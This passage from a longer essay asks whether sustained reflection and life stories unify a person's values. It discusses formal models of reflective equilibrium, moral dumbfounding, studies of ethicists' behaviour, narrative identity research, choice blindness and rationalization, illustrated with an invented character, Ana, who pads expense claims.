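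The 2024 critique questions whether this shows causation. Surveys can show that people who know someone gay are more tolerant, but people may also seek contact with a group after their view of it has started to improve. Gay people are also more likely to come out to those they expect to take it well.

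## Does sustained reflection bring a person's values together?

Ana settles the conflict between the dog and the pig by changing one judgment or adding one distinction. If she did the same for her views on lying, charity and everything else, and looked for principles that covered them all, she might end up with a single set of values. Moral philosophers do roughly this for a living, so researchers have a detailed account of the procedure and a group of people to test it on.

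### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

The procedure comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to explain how people can justify rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). We trust a rule of logic because it allows the inferences we accept, and we trust an inference because it follows a rule we accept. When the two clash, we revise one of them. John Rawls later used the idea to support his theory of justice and named it reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit each other because she has adjusted both.

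Rawls limited the process to "considered" judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person making one should be well informed, calm and confident, and should not stand to gain from the answer. Ana's opinion that rounding up a taxi fare is harmless fails the last condition, because she keeps the extra $8. If she applied Rawls's conditions strictly, she would have to set aside many of the judgments that dissonance had shifted in her favour.

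In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her starting judgments and changes only a few of them. In a wide one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other fields. Rawls preferred the wide kind, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it. He also accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that her starting judgments or the course of her reflection might decide which she reached. He put that problem aside, but it matters for unification because, if several equilibria are possible, Ana could make her values coherent in several incompatible ways.

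### A version that a computer can run

For decades philosophers described this method in metaphors. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into rules that a computer can follow. An imaginary person has a set of judgments (they call them commitments) and a theory, which is a set of one or more principles. She gives each combination a score between 0 and 1:

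score = 0.35 × fit + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The weights are choices, and others are possible. With seven statements under discussion, the three parts are:

fit = 1 − (mismatch / 7)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of statements the theory implies)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting judgments she no longer holds / 7)²

Mismatch rises by 1 for each judgment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each statement that the theory implies but she doesn't yet hold. A theory counts as implying its own principles. Because of the squares, the first few departures matter little and later ones matter more.

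She then alternates between picking the theory that scores best given her current judgments and picking the judgments that score best given that theory. She stops when neither step changes anything, which must happen eventually because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

In one of their examples, Beisbart and colleagues use letters for the statements. Ana could hold judgments with the same logical links. Suppose she starts with the five judgments in the table below and knows two principles that might organize them. The first is that lying is wrong, whoever hears the lie. The second is that betraying people who trust you personally is wrong, but other deceit is fine. The two principles conflict. The first doesn't cover keeping secrets, and the second doesn't settle what she owes a neighbour she has only just met.

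1. No single principle covers all five judgments. Two theories tie for the best score, and she picks one by chance: the trust principle, with her judgment about the neighbour added as a second principle. The score is 0.970.
2. She adjusts her judgments to the theory. An accounts department doesn't trust her personally, so she decides that padding a claim is fine (0.987).
3. She looks at the theory again. The judgment about the neighbour explains nothing except itself, so she gains more in simplicity by removing it than she loses in fit (0.991).
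4. She now has a judgment that her theory doesn't support, and she gives it up (0.992).
5. Nothing she can change in either step improves the score, so she stops.

If chance had favoured the other theory in step 1, she would have ended with the first principle.

| Ana's judgment | At the start | If she ends with "lying is wrong" | If she ends with "don't betray trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to her sister is wrong | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
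| Padding an expense claim is wrong | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Bluffing a stranger over a price is fine | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Giving a new neighbour a false excuse is wrong | Agrees | Agrees | No view |
| Passing on a friend's secret is wrong | Agrees | No view | Agrees |

The two endings have the same score, and in both her judgments match her theory exactly. Either would count as unified in the sense of being coherent, but she would submit different expense claims depending on which one she acted on.

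This example is small and tidy, but the procedure usually works. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of starting judgments, and in 95% of the runs the imaginary person reached a combination with the highest possible score. In three-quarters of those runs, her theory and judgments also matched exactly. When they kept the starting judgments and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

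### Do different starting points lead to the same end?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to test an old objection to Rawls's method, that people who start with different judgments will still disagree after using it. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven statements and ran the model on each set twice, from different random starting judgments. About half of the 26,000 runs ended in full equilibrium, meaning the best possible score and an exact match between theory and judgments. He analysed only those runs.

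Of these 13,621 runs, 77% had only one possible endpoint. In the rest, the same person with the same starting judgments could reach different endpoints depending on how they broke ties, as Ana could. Freivogel compared pairs of starting points that each led to a single endpoint, and the two endpoints were identical in 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%).

Agreement did rise, however. Only 7% of the paired starting points were compatible, meaning that one person could hold both sets of judgments without contradiction, compared with 31% of the paired endpoints. In a second experiment, Freivogel started from every possible set of judgments on seven statements, 2,186 in all, for each of 30 sets of logical links. Typically, 870 of those starting points led to full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different endpoints. So reflection of this kind rules out most combinations of views, but for every statement,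 some endpoints included it and others included its opposite.

Freivogel concludes that the method is pluralist without being arbitrary. That is a fair reading if the question is whether reflection can justify a view, but it is less reassuring for Ana, who wants to know which of the 22 is hers.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled reflection as taking one case at a time, which is closer to how people meet moral problems. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a typical case plus a limit on how many features may differ from it. Suppose Ana judges lies by four features: whether the liar knows the victim, whether the lie costs the victim money, whether the liar planned it, and whether it serves a good cause. Her typical wrong lie is yes, yes, yes, no, and she also condemns any lie that differs from it in one feature.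 She then hears about a planned lie that cost a stranger money but served a good cause. It differs in two features, yet it strikes her as wrong.

She could ignore that feeling, put the case aside, widen her limit, or move her typical case. She can move her typical case in two equally small ways. If she moves it to lies told to strangers, the new principle covers five cases. If she moves it to lies told for good causes, it also covers five, but only two cases are on both lists. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, she can't reopen a case once she has accepted or rejected it, so a choice like this limits all her later ones.

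Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who reflected separately. When the ten started from different principles, they ended with close to ten different ones. When they started from the same principle, the group ended with more principles if more of the cases came with a strong feeling, because each clash between a feeling and the principle was another point at which two people could choose differently. Nearly everyone ended with the same principle only if they also considered the cases in the same order, handled clashes in the same style and agreed on which features mattered most. The simulated people never talked to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation brings real communities together.

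These results come from models that are sensitive to how they are set up. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the first model. Its behaviour depended so much on details, such as the number of statements and the weights, that they drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs. The 27% figure is therefore not an estimate for human beings. The models do show that perfectly careful reflection need not have a unique result, since none of the reasoners they simulate is careless.

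### From many reactions to one goal

Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments that a person can already put into words. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment and builds on shard theory, argued in 2022 that reflection can start further back, with the separate reactions themselves, and end with a single goal. His example is a person camping in a forest, and the argument runs like this:

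1. Many of a person's reactions work without her knowing why. She hears crunching near the tent at night and is suddenly alert.
2. She can notice the reaction and turn it into a rule, such as "watch out for noises like that". She can then use it in planning, by camping away from a waterfall that would drown them out, or teach it to a child.
3. She can ask what the rule is for. The answer, not being ambushed, is a goal, and it suggests precautions the reaction never included, such as watching for movement in the grass.
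4. She can treat her goals in the same way. Avoiding ambushes and running from fights she can't win both look like ways of staying alive.
5. She keeps going until every goal belongs to one overall goal.

People plainly take the first three steps, which also give the clearest account so far of how a heuristic tied to one context could come to apply in others. If Ana asked herself why lying to her sister feels so bad and concluded that she hates leaving people with false beliefs, she would have a reason to look again at her expenses.

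The fourth step is weaker, because the same reactions can point to more than one goal. Ruthenis describes someone whose upbringing gave her the habits of a good person. She might see those habits as rules that matter in themselves or as ways of making people happy, and her interpretation would affect whether she thought she should tell a kind lie. Similarly, a person who flinches at spiders may decide that she dislikes spiders or that she has a reflex she would like to lose.

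The fifth step needs a reason for her to continue. Ruthenis first proposed that whatever shapes a mind will tend to give it a strong drive to unify its goals, because a mind with one explicit goal copes better in unfamiliar surroundings than one with a collection of habits. He later preferred a simpler explanation. Somebody who likes Alice and Bob, and who often has to think about whole populations, will find it convenient to think "I like people". At first this is shorthand, but after years of thinking this way she forgets that it was and comes to care about people in general. On this account, unification depends partly on forgetting, since a perfect reasoner would remember that she started with Alice and Bob.

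Ruthenis also allows that some goals won't merge. A person who loves diamonds and ice cream may end up with only a rate of exchange between them. This makes the conclusion easier to accept but less interesting, because a person who kept the two desires separate and always followed the stronger would often behave the same way.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a different reason for expecting values to merge. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes an agent that comes to see its old values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". He had mainly AI systems in mind, but he thinks people do this too. Rules such as "don't lie" and "don't hurt your friends" don't settle what to say when a friend asks about her terrible novel, or what counts as a lie. A broader value that explains both rules can settle these questions, much as Darwin's theory gave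 a definite meaning to the vague older idea that animals suit their surroundings.

When moral rules conflict, people often follow whichever feels stronger that day or add an exception, without working out a general answer. Expertise in other fields seems to grow by adding exceptions. Chess players, for example, first learn that a rook is worth more than a bishop, then learn many positions in which it isn't. If moral judgment is a similar skill, a thoughtful person's values might become more detailed with experience and harder to state as a principle.

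### What tidying throws away

Ngo accepts that people must choose between keeping their old values as they are, which leaves them vague, and simplifying them, which risks changing them a great deal. Critics think that risk is often too high, and Ana's example shows how such a change might happen. If she settles on "lying is wrong", she stops having any view about passing on a friend's secret. She loses that view because her theory didn't mention secrets and the loose judgment made her score slightly worse, not because anyone argued that secrets don't matter.

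On the other branch, where the loose judgment concerns the neighbour, she drops that judgment in step 4, but only by a tiny margin. If she kept it, her score would fall short of a perfect 1 by (0.35 + 0.10)/49, or 0.45/49, because she would have one mismatch and one abandoned starting judgment. If she drops it, the shortfall is (4 × 0.10)/49, or 0.40/49, because she has no mismatch but has abandoned two starting judgments, and the penalty depends on the square of that number. Had the weight on faithfulness been 0.12 instead of 0.10, with the weight on fit unchanged, the shortfall would have been 0.47/49 for keeping it and 0.48/49 for dropping it, and she would have kept it.

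A real person would probably care far more about a friend's secret than about how elegant a principle is. To keep the model simple, Beisbart and colleagues left out differences in how firmly a person holds each judgment, though they note that they could easily add them. Ana could then protect the judgments she cares about most, but her theory would be less systematic, and how unified she became would depend on how unified she had wanted to be.

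The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the other objection in 2021. He argued that there may be no single answer to what a person would value after ideal reflection, because her conclusions could depend on which arguments she met first or which of many reasonable ways of reflecting she adopted. The simulations support him on this point. Whether any of the possible conclusions has authority over what Ana values now is a separate question.

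### Does reasoning come after the verdict?

All of these accounts assume that reasoning can change a person's judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that it usually doesn't. He thought a moral verdict arrives as a quick feeling, and people then look for reasons to support it, as a lawyer does for a client. In his view, people change each other's minds fairly often, by arguing or simply by showing what they feel, but they rarely reason their way to a new verdict in private. He allowed that philosophers might be an exception.

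Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Most people condemn them. They mention the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, and when the interviewer reminds them that the story excludes both, many say that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

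If he is right, a person who reflects for years may end up with an excellent argument for what she already felt. Her stated principles would become more coherent, but her reactions would be no more unified than before. For example, someone who says she now judges everything by its effect on total happiness might have changed only how she talks about her judgments.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that many people think the brother and sister in the story probably were harmed, whatever the experimenter says, so the reasons they give are sincere and fairly sensible. Cillian McHugh and his colleagues nevertheless found in 2017 that some people admit they have no reason for a verdict they keep, so dumbfounding does seem to occur, though it may be less common than the famous story suggests.

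David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in 2003 that a quick feeling can result from earlier thinking. Some people who give up meat on moral grounds come to find it disgusting, and an observer would see only the disgust. People can also choose what they will react to. Someone who expects to feel guilty after visiting a pig farm, for example, can decide whether to go. Haidt's evidence comes from people's verdicts on a story they have just heard, so it can't rule out this slower influence. Testing for it requires studying people who have thought about the same questions for years.

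### People who reflect for a living

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave trolley cases to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, to other academics and to people outside universities. The order of the cases shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts, and it affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. A philosopher who sees the pushing case first may therefore end up with a different view than one who sees it later about whether it matters that a death is a side effect rather than a means. In one sense she has followed Goodman's advice by fitting her principle to her judgments, but she would not accept the order of the cases as a reason for holding that principle.

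Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection reduces the effects of question order and wording on moral judgments. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. One problem described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. The effects were no smaller among participants who were made to wait, who had expertise on the issue, or who reported already having a stable opinion about it. The delay lasted only seconds, too short to count as sustained reflection, so the findings about expertise and stable opinions are stronger evidence on this question.

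Later results are slightly more favorable to philosophers. In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five common biases and found that some affected expert ethicists too, though the ethicists had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases. Together, these studies show that even after long reflection, some of the judgments it starts from are still fairly easy to sway, but they don't show that philosophers' considered views drift from month to month.

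In a study published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked at conduct rather than judgments about trolleys. They asked 198 professors who specialized in ethics, 208 other philosophy professors and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and giving to charity. They checked some of the answers against records or behaviour. For instance, they sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, and all three groups answered around 60% of them.

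Ethicists held stricter views than the others on some questions, and on none of the eight did they clearly behave better. The answers about meat show the gap most plainly:

| | Thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly | Had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophy professors | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other departments | 19% | 45% |

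The top and bottom rows differ by 41 percentage points in opinion and 8 in reported behaviour. One dinner is a rough measure of how often someone eats meat, and a person can think that eating meat regularly is bad and still eat it now and then. Even so, if a career of moral reflection brought conduct into line with principle, reported behaviour should vary more than it does.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked whether ethicists lived more consistently by their own standards, which bears more directly on whether reflection unifies values. On voting, ethicists showed the strongest link of any group between what they approved of and what they did, but on charity they showed the weakest.

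Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which they held stricter views and reported eating accordingly. Vegetarianism is also the issue on which philosophers have argued most directly about their readers' everyday behavior, so reflection may affect conduct when it is about that conduct. But the study relied on self-reports, and vegetarians may be more likely to take up ethics.

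### A class on eating meat

A comparison of professions can't show what reflection causes, because people choose their professions. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer avoided this problem in their meat-and-charity experiment by assigning each student a topic. Their results, published in 2020, cover 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Each student read an article, could watch a video and joined a 50-minute discussion.

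After the class, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Few students used their dining vouchers, so the evidence about behaviour comes mostly from 13,642 campus restaurant receipts, which the researchers obtained for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of meal-sized purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure was still 52% among the others, but it had fallen to 45% among those who had studied meat, a drop of about one meat purchase in seven.

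The argument, the video, or an hour's discussion with classmates who found the argument convincing changed what the students ate, but Schwitzgebel and his colleagues could not tell which. If the discussion mattered most, Haidt could easily accept the result, since he always thought that people influence each other's moral judgments. The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that moral arguments only justify judgments people have already made, because most of these students liked meat and had good reason to defend eating it.

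The change can last. Andrew Jalil and his colleagues gave economics students a 50-minute lecture on how meat affects the climate and health. Over the next three years, these students' meat purchases were 5.6 percentage points lower than those of students who had heard a different lecture, with no sign of a return to old habits. The lecture gave facts more than moral argument, so the result fits the earlier finding that good information makes it harder for people to keep a convenient judgment.

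Both experiments were limited to food. A student who gave up burgers because she thought causing pain needs a good excuse might also have become gentler with her little brother, or she might only have formed a new habit at the campus restaurant.

It is also odd that an hour of ethics changes what students eat for lunch when decades of it barely affect what professors eat for dinner. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by their own standards, which would explain some of the difference. If so, a student may eat less meat after a discussion in which her classmates gave it up, while an ethics professor who concludes that meat is wrong may keep eating it because she sees her colleagues order it.

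## Do life stories integrate a person's values or rationalize them?

An ethics professor who thinks eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway can usually explain why. People repeat some of these explanations for years, until they become part of their life stories. Psychologists who study life stories think they help to unify a person. But studies of rationalization, which means inventing a reason for something one has already done, have found that people easily give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did.

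### Narrative identity

Dan McAdams, an American personality psychologist, proposed in 1985 that a person's identity is a story about her life. In *Narrative Identity is Existentialist*, he calls it "a self-constructed personal myth", with settings, scenes, characters and themes. He wanted a more definite version of an idea from the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, who held that identity gives adults a sense of sameness and continuity. Researchers now use the term narrative identity for the evolving life story through which a person explains who she is and how she became that way.

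Children have memories but not yet a life story. As teenagers and young adults, people develop autobiographical reasoning, the skill of drawing conclusions about themselves from events. For example, Ana might remember handing back extra change when she was nine and conclude that she has always been honest. According to McAdams's *The Episodic Man*, people get better at connecting events as they reach midlife, and in old age they tend to simplify and soften the past.

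He describes a loop in which people tell stories about themselves, watch how others react, revise the stories and use them to interpret new events. Suppose Ana tells friends how she once drove back to a restaurant to pay for a dessert the waiter had left off the bill. They admire her for it, so she tells the story again, and the next time a waiter undercharges her, she remembers it and speaks up. One honest act could lead to others in new places this way. But Ana has probably never told those friends about the taxi fare, so their reactions can't affect how she behaves at work.

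### How researchers code a life story

In McAdams's standard interview, people divide their lives into chapters, as if writing a book, and describe particular scenes, such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. They also talk about their future and their beliefs. Many studies ask only for a few written scenes. Coders then score each account for several features, illustrated here with invented sentences:

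| Feature | What coders look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The narrator achieves things and influences her own life | "I decided to leave, and I found a better job" |
| Communion | Closeness and care | "My sister and I got through that winter together" |
| Redemption | Something bad leads to something good | "Getting sacked taught me to be straight about money" |
| Contamination | Something good turns bad | "I loved that job until they checked my expenses" |
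| Coherence | Events follow an order, have causes and connect to each other | "I've always hated lying, which is why I left my first job" |

Coherence is closest to what consolidation requires. *Impaired coherence of life narratives of patients with schizophrenia* distinguishes causal coherence, which is high when a narrator explains how she became a different person, from thematic coherence, which is high when a theme connects different episodes. Two raters who scored whole life stories agreed well on both (0.85 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters can therefore reliably measure whether Ana describes her life as guided by honesty, but they don't check whether honesty actually guided it.

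McLean, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical structure of narrative identity*, tested whether the many features researchers measure in life stories reflect a smaller number of underlying ones. They analysed 2,565 narratives by 855 young and middle-aged adults and found three groups of features: motives and feelings (such as agency, communion and redemption), autobiographical reasoning, and the structure of the account (such as whether a stranger could follow it). Motives and feelings had the most reliable link to well-being.

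So telling a clear story and drawing lessons from it are partly separate skills, and neither is the same as having unified values. The codes also leave out most of what a person values. For example, someone who describes building up a charity and someone who describes building up a fraud could get the same score for agency.

### Do people tell the same story twice?

If a life story helps to keep a person's values the same, the story itself should be fairly stable. *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* followed people who retold their whole lives after 4, 8 and 12 years. It reports substantial rank-order stability over four and eight years in stories of getting the achievement or closeness the narrator wanted, meaning that people who described more of either than others tended to do so again later. Stories of getting closeness were still stable after twelve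 years. Stories of failing to get closeness varied more erratically.

Earlier studies had found less stability, probably because they asked for separate scenes. When McAdams and his colleagues asked students for ten key scenes and then asked again three months and three years later, the students mostly chose different scenes. A person telling her whole life story has to organize it, which may lead her to rely on a settled idea of who she is. She may also tell the same events again, in which case we would expect the same scores.

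Changing the scenes is the better test. If Ana picks ten new scenes and honesty is again a common theme, the theme doesn't depend on which memories she picked. It would pass a version of the earlier test, in which a real variable should be recoverable from any subset of the evidence. But the evidence here is what she said, so the variable might be a value, a cheerful temperament or a way of talking.

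### Stories that came before change

Jonathan Adler's *Living into the story* (2012) tested whether changes in people's stories come before changes in their mental health. Forty-seven adults wrote personal narratives and completed a mental health measure before starting psychotherapy and after each session, 12 times in all. Coders scored the nearly 600 narratives for agency and coherence. Agency rose during therapy, and people whose agency rose more also improved more. The rise in agency came before the improvement.

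This order counts against the idea that people feel better first and then rewrite their stories to match. It doesn't show that the stories caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group outside therapy and a good therapist might change the story quickly and the symptoms slowly. People got better as their stories showed them having more control over their lives, but coherence, Adler's measure of how unified a story was, did not rise.

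A later study by Adler, Turner and colleagues, *Variation in narrative identity is associated with trajectories of mental health*, scored the life stories of 89 adults in late midlife and followed their mental health for four years. Those who told more stories of agency and redemption, and fewer of contamination, had better mental health over that time. The outcome was again mental health, and someone with quite disconnected values could be mentally healthy.

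William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy came closer to testing conduct in 2013. They asked people who had recently stopped drinking to describe their last drink. Some described it as the start of a positive change in themselves. Over the following months, 83% of those people stayed sober, compared with 44% of the rest, and the difference remained when Dunlop and Tracy controlled for severity of alcoholism, involvement in Alcoholics Anonymous and personality. Robert West reported in 2006 that people who thought of themselves as ex-smokers a week after quitting were more likely to be abstinent six months later.

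These are large differences in behaviour that people find hard to change. However, Dunlop and Tracy followed a small group and did not assign the stories at random. A person whose cravings are already fading may find it easier to describe her last drink as a turning point. Someone who has told researchers that she has changed may also find it harder to admit a relapse. Redemptive stories don't help everyone, either. In a 2017 study of adults who had grown up with an alcoholic parent, those who told more redemptive stories had poorer emotional functioning.

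### Reasons for choices nobody made

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen for the knit or the workmanship. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices by guessing at a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

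Choosing between stockings doesn't bear on a person's character, though, and because the four pairs were identical, there was no good reason to find. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions with the choice-blindness method, which Johansson had used with faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had peeled away to expose reversed versions of some statements. If a participant had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden, the sheet now showed that she agreed it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read the answer aloud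 and explain it.

In slightly under half of the reversals, participants either corrected the answer or claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal. Raters who didn't know which answers had changed judged from participants' statements that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals, and participants accepted about a third of the reversals even when their original answers were at the ends of the scale.

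Giving good reasons for a moral view is therefore weak evidence that a person holds it. Hall and colleagues note that their results also pose a problem for Haidt's view that moral verdicts begin as feelings, since a reversed answer should have felt wrong. But some participants may have trusted the written answers over their memory, and opinions on email monitoring are less central to most people than honesty towards their families. Politically active participants noticed more of the reversals on current issues. No one has shown that Ana would defend lying to her sister if her questionnaire were altered to show that she approved of it.

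Strandberg and colleagues showed that the effect can outlast the conversation. In their first experiment, 140 people rated political statements on a tablet, which moved two of their answers to the other side of a 100-point scale. They then went over these answers with an experimenter, and rated the statements again a few minutes later and after a week. The table shows how many points further towards the false answers people had moved:

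| Comparison | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that people accepted, against false answers they corrected | 22 | 13 |
| All false answers, against answers the tablet left alone | 13 | 5 |

The lower row is the fairer comparison. The tablet chose at random which answers to change, but people decided which changes to accept, and they mostly accepted them on questions where they had felt less confident. Those opinions might have shifted more anyway.

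Half the participants also had to give reasons for their answers. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons for it moved about 10 points further. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that inventing reasons strengthens the change, which fits the finding that writing an essay for higher fees made students slightly more favourable to them. But people asked for reasons also corrected somewhat more of the false answers, so those who accepted them may have differed from the people who accepted them without being asked for reasons. Across all the false answers, accepted or not, giving reasons added only 3 points, which could be chance. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment, with 232 people, replicated their findings.

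An invented reason can thus have an effect for at least a week, though most of the effect had faded by then. But each time Ana fills in a form, she may tell herself again that everyone pads their claims, and no experiment has measured the effect of months of repetition.

### Remembering oneself as fairer

A person can also protect her story by changing what she remembers. Ryan Carlson and his colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 3,190 people. Participants divided money with others and later tried to recall how much they had given. On average they remembered giving more than they had, even when they could earn money by being accurate. The errors came mainly from people who had given less than they thought was fair. The effect disappeared when people didn't feel responsible for how little they had given.

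Ordinary forgetting wouldn't produce that pattern, since people can forget amounts they weren't responsible for just as easily. The result is some evidence that people really hold these standards, because someone who didn't care about fairness would have no reason to remember herself as fairer than she was. But it also shows how a standard someone really holds can fail to change her behaviour. Blasi's account of moral identity relies on people condemning themselves when they fall short, and they can't do that if they remember having met the standard. If Ana padded her last five claims by $8 each but remembers padding only one, by a few dollars, she still sees herself as honest and keeps padding her claims.

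### Is there a self behind the story?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity, which is not a part of a chair but helps an engineer predict when the chair will tip over. He thought the self was a useful fiction at the centre of a person's many stories. Nobody can find out whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his shoulder if Conan Doyle never mentioned one. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Ana's honesty covers taxi fares if nothing in her story or conduct has settled it. Dennett's self is a summary of what she does and says, not a cause of it.

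David Velleman agreed that people invent themselves, but argued that the result can be true. Dennett had imagined a robot that writes a novel whose hero has adventures like the robot's own. Velleman added that such a robot could consult the novel and do what its hero would do next. He thought human beings are like this because they want to make sense to themselves, and so tend to act as their story leads them to expect. If Ana thinks "I'm the kind of person who goes back to pay", she has a reason to go back, so her summary of herself becomes one of the causes of what she does.

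Velleman's account explains why a story might make someone stable, but it is less clear why the story would make her consistent across situations. Ana's story could be "I never cheat people I love, and the company can look after itself," and she acts in keeping with it every time she pads a claim.

In 2004 Galen Strawson denied both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone ought to. He called himself "Episodic" because he knows he has a past but doesn't feel that his present self was there in it. He also suspected that people who keep retelling their lives move further from the truth. McAdams has since described Donald Trump as someone who lives from one episode to the next without a story connecting them. McAdams thereby concedes that not everyone needs a story to function, though a portrait of one politician drawn from public records can't show how common such people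 are. If some Episodic people are reliably kind across situations, stories can't be the only thing that unifies values.

### Can an invented reason become a real one?

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, offered the strongest defence of made-up reasons. His argument runs like this:

1. Habits, instincts and social norms influence much of what people do, without any calculation about how to get what they want.
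2. Natural selection, experience and culture shaped these influences, so they usually lead to useful actions.
3. After acting, a person works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible.
4. She adopts those beliefs and desires, and can use them when she plans.

Cushman gives the example of a baby who backs away from the edge of a drop on instinct, with no belief about heights. If the baby then concludes that it moved because it believed heights were dangerous, it is wrong about its reason but has gained a true and useful belief.

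He compares the third step to Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that she cares about strangers' property. She reckons that someone who cares would hand in a lost phone 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't would do so 50% of the time. After she hands one in:

P(cares | handed it in) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.44

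After five such acts the figure is 0.89. A habit from childhood might explain all five. If so, she has learned nothing true about her past motives. But if she now adopts the concern, she can act on it in a situation the habit never covered, such as finding a stranger's bank details.

This fills a gap in shard theory by describing how a context-bound heuristic could become a value that a person uses in other contexts. Ruthenis's camper, who asks what her reaction to a noise is for, does something similar on purpose. But the same calculation works on any habit. After five padded claims, Ana can conclude just as confidently that she doesn't care about the company's money. Rationalizing each habit separately would give her clearer values that conflict as much as the habits did.

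Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes goes wrong. If you want a cookie and know that the cookies are in the kitchen, but wander into the living room, you gain nothing by deciding that you never wanted one. His defence of rationalization works only if useful habits outnumber slips, and by "useful" he means good for survival and reproduction. An action can be useful in this sense without being kind or honest, and padding expenses might be an example.

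*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) similarly objects that Cushman goes much too far in arguing that rationalization is mostly right on average, because its value depends on the domain. Instincts about heights had millions of years to improve, but people don't inherit good instincts about expense forms. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) stresses the danger of delusion. People need an accurate picture of the world and of themselves to plan, and rationalization puts errors into it. For example, Ana will not budget well if she believes that she never cared about the money.

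Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questioned whether there is much rationalization to explain. Cushman relies heavily on dissonance research, including free-choice experiments, and he wrote before the 39-laboratory study, in which choice had no detectable effect. He has better evidence in a study that avoids the flaw Chen and Risen found. The experimenters tricked participants into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Participants came to like the "chosen" one more, though they had made no choice that could have revealed an existing preference. Like the political false answers, this shows that the process exists, but not how often it changes anything that matters.

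Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), including Dennett, accept the phrase "useful fiction" in *The rationale of rationalization*, their reply to Cushman, but ask what exactly is fictional. Cushman writes as if some beliefs and desires are real and rationalization adds invented ones. On Dennett's view, ascribing any belief or desire is partly a way of making sense of behaviour, so Ana's real concern for strangers may be less distinct from her invented one than Cushman assumes.

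Other critics suggested that rationalizing is useful mainly because it makes people more predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners. A colleague who hears Ana explain that she always returns what she borrows will lend her things, and will be annoyed if she doesn't bring them back. Colleagues like this give people a reason to live up to their explanations, as Kumar and May thought friends do when they argue about meat. On this account, the effect is limited to what others can see.

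Cushman's account predicts that people trained to rationalize will plan better afterwards, and that people who can't rationalize will plan worse. He gave little direct evidence for either prediction.

### Stories that come true and stories that cover up

When a person's story doesn't match her conduct, she can close the gap by changing her behaviour, her story or her memory. Suppose Ana's story gives her an honesty of 8 out of 10, while her conduct, which she at first remembers correctly, rates a 4. Each month she closes a fifth of the gap in one of these ways. After six months:

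| What changes | Honesty in her story | Honesty she remembers | Actual honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her behaviour | 8 | 7 | 7 |
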